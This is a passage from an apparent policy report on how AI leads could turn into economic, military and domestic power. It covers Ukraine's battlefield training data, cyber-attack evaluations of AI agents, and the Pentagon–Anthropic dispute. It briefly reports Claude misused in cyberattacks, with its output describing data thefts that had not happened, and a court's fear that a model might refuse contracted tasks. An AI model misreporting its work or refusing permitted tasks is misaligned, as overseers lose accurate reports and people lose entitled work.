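Governments can also give their companies data that foreign rivals can't get. For example, a company that analyses street video for the police gains access to a huge collection of faces. It may then use the video, or an algorithm trained on it, to develop products for shops and other private customers. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tested how much this helps. They identified 7,837 Chinese companies that make face-recognition AI, then searched nearly 3 million government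 contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those that public security agencies, such as city police departments, had awarded them.

The economists could not see how much data each company received, so they used the number of high-resolution cameras per inhabitant that each local government had bought. They called a contract "data-rich" if the area's number was above the median when the agency awarded the contract, and "data-scarce" if it was below.

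Comparing companies that won contracts with those that didn't would have been misleading, because a police contract also brings money, reputation and political connections. So they compared changes in output before and after a company's first police contract, and asked whether the change was larger when the contract was data-rich. They call this a triple-differences design:

y_it = Σ_T β₁T (T_it × Data_i) + Σ_T β₂T T_it + α_t + γ_i + ε_it

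y_it is the number of commercial software products that company i has registered by half-year t. T_it marks the number of half-years since the company's first contract, and Data_i is 1 if that contract was data-rich and 0 if not. γ_i removes permanent differences between companies, α_t removes changes that affected the whole industry, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. β₂ measures how the number of products changes around any police contract, and β₁ measures the extra effect of a data-rich one.

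After three years, companies with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20.2 percent over their output before the contract. They had also released 2.9 more products for government customers, an increase of 51.9 percent. Commercial output rose even though work for the police could have distracted companies from their other customers. The two groups had developed at similar rates before the contracts, which makes it more believable that the data caused the difference. Companies with data-rich contracts were older and better funded, but allowing for this barely changed the result.

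The study counts products, not sales or profits, and the software that sorted them by customer had a median accuracy of only 72 percent. Face recognition also depends unusually heavily on the kind of data police forces collect. Beraja and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that a state can use its data to help particular companies, but not that it can make a whole economy grow faster this way. Other governments with street cameras could do the same if their laws and voters allowed it.

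### Factories that build factories

The most extreme route to industrial power needs robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they describe as a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) ask how fast industry could grow once AI can do nearly all mental work. They expect growth to begin with AI directing human workers. AI would watch each worker through a phone's camera and microphone, suggest what to do next, and plan the work of whole factories. They estimate that this could double the output of individual workers and triple that of firms, and that office workers moving to manual jobs could double output again. Together, these gains would increase output roughly tenfold, but multiplying them may count some twice, because good workers are part of what makes firms productive.

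Robots would then replace the human workers. Once a group of factories can make every part of its own robots and machines, it can keep doubling without waiting for more people. Davidson and Hadshar think molecule-sized machines might eventually build things even faster, though this idea is much more speculative.

To estimate the first doubling, they compare what American manufacturers produce in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. (The note gives both figures in billions, presumably by mistake for trillions.)

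$5.4 trillion of capital ÷ $2.6 trillion of yearly output ≈ 2.1 years

They expect better management by AI to shorten this to about a year. Their other method starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories and the savings from AI design work raises this to about a year. An appendix at one point gives "a few years" instead. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

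Growth would speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. From the history of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it took three doublings, and the first three took a year each, there would be 8 times as many robots after three years, and the doubling time would fall to six months. There would be 64 times as many after four and a half years and 512 times as many after five and a quarter. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the shortest possible doubling time is days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

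All this assumes that robots can match human workers at every physical task, that people don't stop the process, and that materials don't run short. Davidson and Hadshar argue that material shortages have never capped economic growth before, because people found substitutes and used resources more efficiently. But those economies grew by a few percent a year and had decades to adapt. The calculation from American manufacturing also leaves out mines and power stations, which would have to expand as fast as the factories. It shows what would follow from self-building factories, but gives little reason to expect them soon.

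### How long it takes to outgrow the world

Even a modest difference in growth can change the balance between countries if it lasts. Suppose a country produces 25 percent of the world's output, so the rest of the world produces three times as much. If the country grows at rate g and everyone else at rate r, it reaches half of world output after

t = ln 3 / ln((1 + g) / (1 + r)) years

| Leader's yearly growth | Growth elsewhere | Time to reach half of world output |
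|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 3% | about 227 years |
| 10% | 3% | about 17 years |
| 30% | 3% | about 5 years |

These growth rates are assumptions, and forecasts don't narrow them down much. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found published estimates that AI will add from 0.1 to 30 percent to annual growth over the next decade. The 3.5 percent comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, in which economists forecast that rate for the United States if AI progresses rapidly. On average, they gave that scenario a 14 percent chance. Growth at that rate would make the American economy a quarter larger in 2050 than in their ordinary forecast, but would hardly change its share of the world's output if other countries grew at 3 percent.

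The example also assumes that nobody else learns to grow faster. If the leader grew at 30 percent and the rest of the world matched that rate after three years, the leader's share would stop rising at about 40 percent.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that a time lag matters more if growth keeps accelerating. Suppose two economies follow the same growth path, one a year behind the other, and output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, then in six months, and so on. After four years the leader is only 19 percent larger. After seven years it is twice as large, and less than a year later it is almost nine times as large, though the lag is still one year. The essay concludes that the leading country could outgrow everyone else combined, but only if it tried hard to. A comment on the essay at LessWrong, an online forum, disputes that condition,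 arguing that leaks and spying happen at human speed. If the leader were progressing a hundred times faster than normal, its secrets would not spread a hundred times faster, so it might pull away without any special effort.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's report for the research institute RAND, treats a country's use of AI and its infrastructure as separate from the quality of its models. A summary of the report uses DeepSeek to show how cheaper training may give a country that is behind equally good models without giving it more data centres or more companies that use the models.

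### Why the gains may spread instead

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that spreading a general technology through the whole economy matters more to a nation's rise than inventing it or dominating the newest industry. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading industrial power. American manufacturers used machine tools and standard parts in everything from guns to bicycles, and American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, and Ding's explanation is that computers and computing skills spread more widely in America.

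On this view, a country gets more industrial power from a million competent AI users than from the world's best model. The United States could still keep its lead, since it has often been good at spreading technology. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026), discussing a paper on the gap in AI adoption, points out that American investment in information technology has been well above Europe's since at least the 1990s, and that America's lead in output per hour has grown since the mid-1990s. European companies could buy the same computers, so access alone did not bring equal gains.

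*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives reasons to expect slow adoption of AI. After researchers invent a method, somebody has to turn it into a dependable product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. Electric motors brought only modest gains to factories designed around a steam engine's central drive shaft. The large gains came when owners rebuilt factories around separate motors, which took about forty years. Mistakes in fields such as medicine can also do serious harm, so users have good reason to wait for proof. When outside researchers checked a widely used American tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, they found that it had missed two thirds of the cases.

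The comparison with electricity may be too pessimistic. Software reaches customers over existing networks, and hundreds of millions of people tried ChatGPT within about two years. If AI becomes able to do whole jobs, new companies could also organise themselves around it from the start. Still, only about 18 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau around the start of 2026 that they used AI in any part of their business. That figure includes light use, and the OECD thinks large productivity gains probably require firms to build AI into their main operations. It adds that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use so many more tokens that the cost of a task can rise even while the price per token falls.

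Competition strengthens Ding's case. If the price of using AI models keeps falling towards the cost of running them, most of the benefit will go to the companies that use AI, wherever they are, and some will go to the few suppliers of chips and other scarce inputs. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis of AI's likely economic winners argues that a country's labour market, public finances and readiness for change will matter as much as its lead in AI. Countries without a broad lead may keep some bargaining power if they control an important input.

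Physical limits would slow every route that needs more machines or data centres. If a grid connection takes two years, for example, robot factories that need one can't double every few months. Marciniak reports that Ireland's energy regulator adopted a new policy on connecting data centres to the grid because their electricity demand was growing fast. In parts of London, a shortage of grid capacity has delayed new housing, and a Chilean court required one data centre's assessment to cover climate effects.

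However, some of these limits are political, and a government could remove them. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage here, and even win the industrial race after losing the race to build human-level AI. China would enter the industrial race already installing more than half of the world's new industrial robots.

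### Which facts would settle it

Revenue, investment and the number of competitors are all growing very fast, and both sides can cite these trends as evidence for their view. The observations below would be more informative.

| What to measure | Result that suggests a lasting lead | Result that suggests the gains spread |
|---|---|---|
| Time for followers to match the best model | The lag grows from months to years | It stays at a few months or shrinks |
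| Prices compared with running costs | The leader can charge far more than its costs and keep its customers | Rivals keep forcing prices down |
| Research speed in controlled trials with equal compute | Teams with the newest private models finish much faster | The gain is small, or models on sale give nearly the same gain |
| Productivity by country | It rises mainly where the leading developers are | It rises wherever firms adopt AI widely |
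| Robot production | Doubling times fall well below six years and factories need few people | Parts, power or permits hold it back |

The research trials would be the most useful early warning, because productivity statistics arrive late and governments revise them for years. The trials are also the hardest for outsiders to run, because a laboratory doesn't have to release its best model or even announce that it has one. A laboratory could therefore be well ahead before published tests showed a growing gap.

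## How could a lead in data and compute become military power?

Ukraine has turned footage of its war into training data that richer armies lack, and its weapons makers already use it at the front. This is the clearest case of scarce data adding to military strength, though the data helps mainly with drones and similar weapons. Extra compute lets an army analyse more intercepted messages, attempt more cyberattacks and compare more plans. Some argue that these gains could give one state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all its rivals, but this has not been shown. The main reason for doubt is nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike.

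### What Ukraine records

Thousands of daylight and infrared cameras, most of them on drones, film the war in Ukraine. Much of the footage reaches DELTA, the system that shows Ukrainian commanders where their own and enemy forces are. The team behind DELTA also built Avengers Labs, a platform for training AI models. The platform holds 5 million labelled images of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

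A label marks what a picture shows, and the model learns by trying to predict the label. *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) points out that people with combat experience label Ukraine's data. They can presumably spot a gun under a net that an office worker would miss. Developers choose from categories such as tanks in winter or lorries at night, according to *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's summary of a New York Times report.

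Published counts of the data differ. The ministry reports 5 million frames, UNIAN reports 5 million videos, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* mentions over 6 million detections of objects. The two ministries' figures are consistent, since one frame can show several objects, but 5 million videos would be a far larger collection. At 25 frames a second, 5 million frames would make only about 56 hours of video, so most of their value must come from how they were chosen and labelled.

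Raw footage is much more plentiful. *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that the American company Enabled Intelligence offers NATO and Ukrainian users a dataset with over 500,000 hours of drone video from the war. Ukraine also runs a related service, Brave1 Dataroom, which over 100 Ukrainian companies already use (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*).

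The ministry describes two common uses of the trained models. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself through the last part of its flight. In the other, the drone flies to an assigned area and finds a target by itself. Both make the drone less dependent on a radio link to its pilot, which Russia can jam. Steckler and Winter-Levy say the weakness of that link accounts for most failed missions. Most AI drones still need a person to confirm the target before they strike, UNIAN reports, although both armies have used a few that don't.

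### Training a model without taking the data

A foreign company first has to pass Ukrainian checks. The ministry refuses firms that do business in Russia, are under sanctions, or have owners or managers with Russian ties. It also applies its export-control procedures to foreign applicants.

An approved company trains its model in a "sandbox", a closed computer system on encrypted cloud servers outside Ukraine. The company picks a type of target, and the model learns from matching images that the company cannot download. The developers then check how many targets the model misses and how often it reports one that isn't there. If the model does well enough, they can load it into a drone's computer and use it in the field. LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026) adds that the ministry anonymises the data and delays its release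 to avoid endangering soldiers.

The data is free, but companies must give Ukraine's armed forces licences for the software they develop with it. The licence agreements contain no separate human-rights clauses, according to Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026), another summary of the New York Times report. Ukraine holds that the governments receiving access are responsible for obeying the laws of war.

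These rules protect the pictures better than their value, because a model that leaves the sandbox has already learned from them. Ukraine can then withhold only the next batch. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that a partner who ends the arrangement loses the new footage it would need to keep its models current. Ukraine's control is also incomplete because the servers are in another country and presumably subject to that country's laws.

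### From the January announcement to the British terms

In January 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced that allies would be able to train models on combat data (United24 Media, *Ukraine to Share Battlefield Data to Allies, Fueling AI-Driven and Defense Systems*, citing a Financial Times report of 21 January). He opened the scheme on 12 March, saying that partners could train models without seeing sensitive material (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). In April, Ukraine promised German partners data from DELTA and other systems (Antoniuk, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, 2026).

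On 24 August Britain and Ukraine signed an agreement on access to Avengers Labs. In return, Britain offered the help of its universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. Three days later a defence source said that Britain might also use the data to support military decisions (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

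Both governments call Britain the first international partner to get access to Ukraine's AI training platform, despite the earlier German deal. Ukraine had shared combat-derived data with allies before, but had not let a foreign country use the platform (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*).

The September terms invited up to 12 British companies to compete for places. Proposals must be useful to both armies, and the main aim is to build drone swarms that can keep working together when they lose satellite navigation or contact with their operators. In November Denmark signed a letter of intent on similar cooperation, according to *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access* (Singsit, 2026).

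### How good are the models?

Ukraine's defence ministry says a system trained on this data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time. The ministry doesn't explain how it tested this. Calculating the share of all targets detected requires knowing how many there were, including the hidden ones. The figure may instead be the share of targets that a trained person could see in the same video, which would be a lower standard.

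The head of a company that uses the platform gave another figure, under 5 percent false positives during training. This could be the share of non-military vehicles wrongly flagged or the share of alarms that are wrong. Suppose drones film 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them military, and a model detects 70 percent of the military ones. If it also flags 5 percent of the other vehicles, it would raise 14 correct alarms and 49 false ones. If instead 5 percent of its alarms are false, 19 out of 20 would be correct. The first model might still be useful at the front, where nearly every vehicle is military, but dangerous in a city.

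Ukraine also says that more than 30 of its companies train models on the platform and that three resulting products are used on the battlefield. United24 Media's *Ukraine Opens AI Dataroom With Real Battlefield Data for Defense Companies* repeats a broader official claim that dozens of AI systems operate at the front, for tasks such as navigating without GPS and forecasting enemy behaviour. These figures show that soldiers use AI, but they don't measure how much it helps them.

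There is less evidence from outside the government. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Her report drew heavily on people inside Ukraine's defence sector rather than on a controlled test. In March 2026 the Ukrainian company SkyFall clearly won the first phase of an American drone competition, but its drone trails a fibre-optic cable, which avoids jamming without AI. The win is therefore stronger evidence of Ukraine's manufacturing ability than of the value of its data.

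### Will the data work in another war?

Some of the data from the war in Ukraine already applies elsewhere. Iran fires the same kind of Shahed drone that Russia uses, and in March 2026 Ukraine sent anti-drone specialists to four Middle Eastern countries that had asked for help. Pictures of Shaheds over Kyiv should help a model recognise Shaheds over the Gulf, provided it is also trained on some images with desert backgrounds.

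Slovo i Dilo reports that Bondar doubts the data will be as effective in conflicts with different weapons and equipment. A war over Taiwan, for instance, would involve warships and long flights over water, and footage of Russian tanks in snow does little to prepare a model for those. Britain hopes to use drone swarms to hunt submarines in the North Atlantic. Work on how drones coordinate may help there, but the pictures of targets probably won't.

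The data also goes out of date, because armies change their behaviour once they know what the other side can see. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, describes how Russian and Ukrainian troops already use decoys that copy the appearance, heat and radar signature of real equipment. If a labeller mistakes a decoy for a tank, the model learns the mistake. Ukraine could measure how far the data has gone out of date by training a model on footage from 2024 and testing it on footage from 2026.

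Steckler and Winter-Levy accept that battlefield data loses value, but they expect Ukraine's advantage to last for now because the war keeps producing new data. Peace would end that flow. Russia is also collecting data from the war, UNIAN notes, though it isn't known whether it shares any with Iran, China or North Korea.

### What other armies do with their secret data

The United States has plenty of sensors but keeps little of what they record. An official quoted by Steckler and Winter-Levy says that American warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw data a day and that the Navy's surface fleet saves only a tiny part of it. Steckler and Winter-Levy add that American and Israeli combat data comes largely from overhead surveillance and operations against weaker opponents, which makes it a poor guide to a war between large armies that use many drones.

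The Pentagon's Project Maven has worked on analysing drone video since 2017. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that an American army corps using Maven's software could match the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That comparison came from the corps's own assessment of its exercises. In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train special versions of their models on classified data in secure facilities.

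In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's signals-intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was building a language model from intercepted Arabic phone calls and messages, with a training set of about 100 billion words. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military researchers had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama model using about 100,000 records of military conversations. Both militaries could build on published methods or models by adding data that nobody else had.

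Data from nuclear tests is some of the scarcest military data. The United States carried out 1,054 tests, the last in 1992. Its laboratories now rely on supercomputer simulations, which they check against the old measurements. China has records of only 45 tests and could not buy the American ones at any price. Better data gives the United States more confidence in its designs, but 45 tests were enough for China to build a nuclear force that other states fear.

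### What extra compute adds

Recognising a tank takes little compute. Suppose a model needs 3 × 10¹¹ operations to learn from one frame once, a plausible figure for a fairly large image model. A hundred passes over Ukraine's 5 million frames would take

3 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁶ × 100 = 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations

That is about a seven-thousandth of the compute used in the main Olmo 3 run, and one modern AI chip could finish the training within a week. The model also has to fit on a small chip in a drone. Control over large data centres therefore gives an army little advantage in this kind of weapon.

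Intelligence work can use much more, depending on how thoroughly the model examines each item. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had used Microsoft's cloud for an archive meant to hold recordings of up to a million phone calls an hour. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token. If each call came to 1,000 tokens once transcribed, a model the size of Olmo 3 could read them all with about 45 chips:

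2 × (32 × 10⁹) × 1,000 × 10⁶ ÷ 3,600 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

Many governments could afford that. But an AI agent that worked through 10 million tokens to follow up a single suspicious call would use 10,000 times as many tokens as the first reading of that call. A country with more chips could investigate far more leads this way, though it would still need people to judge the results. A state that rents its chips can also lose access to them. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli unit's services after investigating the Guardian's report.

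Evaluators have directly measured how compute affects AI performance in cyber operations. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had seven models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a model released in August 2024 to 9.8 for one released in February 2026. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. In April the institute reported that a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had completed all 32 steps in three out of ten attempts.

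Models completed a similar number of extra steps with each tenfold increase in tokens. If that pattern holds, five times the compute per attempt would let them complete at most about 40 percent more steps, so a country with more chips might do better to attack five times as many targets. But the simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and models did much worse in a simulated industrial plant.

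Attackers may not need their own chips either. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though its output sometimes described data thefts that hadn't happened. Defenders can use the same abilities. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. A defender with a lot of compute could check its software before an enemy does, but it would still have to install the repairs on every machine.

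Military planning also gets faster. A US Air Force general said in September 2025 that software in one experiment had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. He added that not all of the software's plans would have worked. In weapons design, computers can compare thousands of designs, but engineers still have to build and test the best ones.

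### The argument for a decisive advantage

Some people think that an AI lead could give one state power over all the others. The Modern War Institute discusses the possibility that superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in every mental task, could become a "wonder weapon" able to break through cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. It repeats a comparison with the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. The argument depends on four claims:

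1. One state gets well ahead in AI and stays there.
2. Its lead produces much better weapons or defences.
3. It can field them before the lead disappears.
4. No rival can answer them.

If the four were independent and each had a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be about 6 percent. But they aren't independent. AI that could invent a new weapon would probably also help to manufacture it, so the chance of all four could be considerably higher.

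Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and a new weapon often takes longer than that to develop, so rivals might have equally good AI before the leader could use its advantage. People who expect a decisive advantage reply that AI will soon speed up AI research, after which a seven-month lead could mean an enormous difference in ability. The present lag is a poor guide to that situation. But the leader might not know how far ahead it was. The Modern War Institute points out that American aircraft could detect the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles, and there will probably be no equivalent sign when somebody first builds superintelligence.

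**Better weapons.** A more capable model doesn't automatically produce a better weapon, because developers still have to test new missiles and sensors, and tests take time and sometimes fail. Cyberattacks are the strongest counterexample, because they need no factory and AI is already getting better at them quickly. But disabling a whole country's forces would be much harder than breaking into a company. American nuclear command and control alone consists of more than 250 systems on land, at sea, in the air and in space, with different levels of automation. An attacker would have to disable enough of a rival's equivalent systems at the same moment, without having tested the attack on them.

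A state that leads in AI may still be slow to field new weapons. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of drones by 2025, but it delivered only hundreds. The Modern War Institute also cites Jeffrey Ding's work on how technologies spread as a reason to doubt that even a powerful AI would have an immediate effect. But procurement can't be relied on to stay slow. Ukraine changes its drones quickly under the pressure of war, and armies can update software overnight. A state that wanted thousands of new missile interceptors or submarine hunters would still have to build them, and rivals would probably notice the factories.

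**No possible answer.** Nuclear states hide submarines and mobile missile launchers so that some will survive a surprise attack and can strike back. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 percent

Even with a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance of destroying all 100 is only 37 percent, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city. The weakest part of this objection is that it treats the launchers as independent, because a breakthrough in finding them might work against nearly all of them at once. For example, AI could combine satellite images with faint traces of a submarine's wake or of the temperature changes it causes in the water.

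But AI would also help the side hiding its missiles. The Modern War Institute suggests using underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine and inserting false images into an enemy's satellite feed. It expects any decisive lead in this contest to be short and hard to recognise at the time. An attacker would need more than a temporary lead. It would have to be almost certain that no missiles remained, because if it mistook a decoy for a submarine, the real submarine could destroy several of its cities.

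Disabling an enemy's commanders might not prevent nuclear retaliation either. Russia has reportedly kept a partly automated Soviet system, Perimeter, that can pass on the authority to launch if a nuclear attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch automatically if hostile forces endangered its nuclear command. Such arrangements make an accidental nuclear war more likely, but they make a wonder weapon much riskier to use. A rival that learned of such a weapon might also threaten the AI leader's data centres before the weapon was ready.

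Nuclear forces protect only the nine states that have them and the allies those states are willing to defend. An army with better drones and cyberattacks could defeat other countries without being able to find nuclear-armed submarines, and many of those countries could not resist a great power even now. A lead in AI could therefore give a state much more power over weaker countries long before it had a decisive advantage over China, Russia or the United States.

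The evidence so far suggests that a lead in data can help in individual battles. Labelled combat footage very probably makes drones better at reaching their targets under jamming, though independent tests would be needed to show how much. Dominance over nuclear rivals would require a capability that no AI system is publicly known to provide, such as tracking every missile submarine for months. Any government that gained such a capability would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

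## Who would hold the power inside a country: companies, governments or a few people?

In the United States, companies own most of the chips and models, and the government has legal authority over the companies. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showed that each side can hurt the other. The government could replace one supplier because it had others, and the company could challenge the government in court. Both checks would be weaker if the country had only one AI project. They would be weaker still if AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, because a few people could then rule without the cooperation of many others.

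### What companies and governments can do to each other

A developer decides who may use its model, at what price and for which purposes. It can suspend a customer who breaks the rules, but it can't switch off a copy that runs on the customer's own servers. Marciniak calls this control "private governance" because the developer's terms can affect people much as public rules do. He thinks the risk to people's rights is greatest when they need the service, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to challenge them.

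Companies also spend money on politics. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a new political fund that started with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. The industry is therefore divided, but AI companies and their investors are paying for much of the argument on both sides.

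The government is a large customer, and it can restrict what a company sells abroad, as it does with Nvidia's chips. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies give priority to defence orders. Joe Biden used it in 2023 to order developers to report their largest training runs, and Donald Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. But emergency powers have limits. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it.

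A Chinese company has much less protection from its government than an American one. In November 2020 regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from listing its shares two days before trading was due to start, and Ant did not sue. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators in a speech the previous month. If China led in AI, its government would probably have more power over its companies' models than the American government has over Anthropic's.

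### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

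On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop those limits as well. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, and might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its models without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

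Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The government argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that it wanted a role in approving operations. He later said the latter claim referred to a meeting where Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception.

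The Pentagon's spokesman, quoted by the local news site WFMD, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed more about who could set the limits than about what the military should do.

Some of the government's fears proved unfounded during the lawsuit. Both sides now accept that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic also can't enforce its usage policy there by technical means, so the two restrictions depended on the contract.

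Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, because the Pentagon had used two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. She found that the first law did not allow Hegseth to order contractors to boycott Anthropic. She also found that the Pentagon was still negotiating with the company a day after formally calling it a security threat. She said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

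In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that its motives did not matter. Law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority relied on Anthropic's control over training and possible updates, even though the government had dropped its claim about models already in use.

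The second ruling now hurts Anthropic because it lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, though other agencies can still buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

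The Pentagon could not stop using Claude immediately. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it to support the bombing of Iran in March. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move to other models was nearly complete. On 20 November Michael said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

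Anthropic also survived the ban. It says the ban cost it billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed this figure. But on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement.

Competition protected both the government and Anthropic. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. If Anthropic had been the only company with a frontier model, the government would have had to accept its terms, take control of the company or do without the model. If the Pentagon had been Anthropic's only large customer, the company could hardly have refused.

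The competition also meant that Anthropic's refusal alone could not stop the military from using AI in the two ways the company objected to. Seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that other developers may now be less willing to set their own limits, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Supporters of the ban see that reluctance as proper. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk).

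### What the White House accord leaves open

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. A company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law, though breaking its promise might embarrass it.

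Those measures concern how a company supervises itself. They don't settle whether a developer may refuse a military use, or what happens if the government punishes it for refusing. An auditor would be more useful if it could report to Congress or the public and had access to the models a company uses only internally.

### One national project or several?

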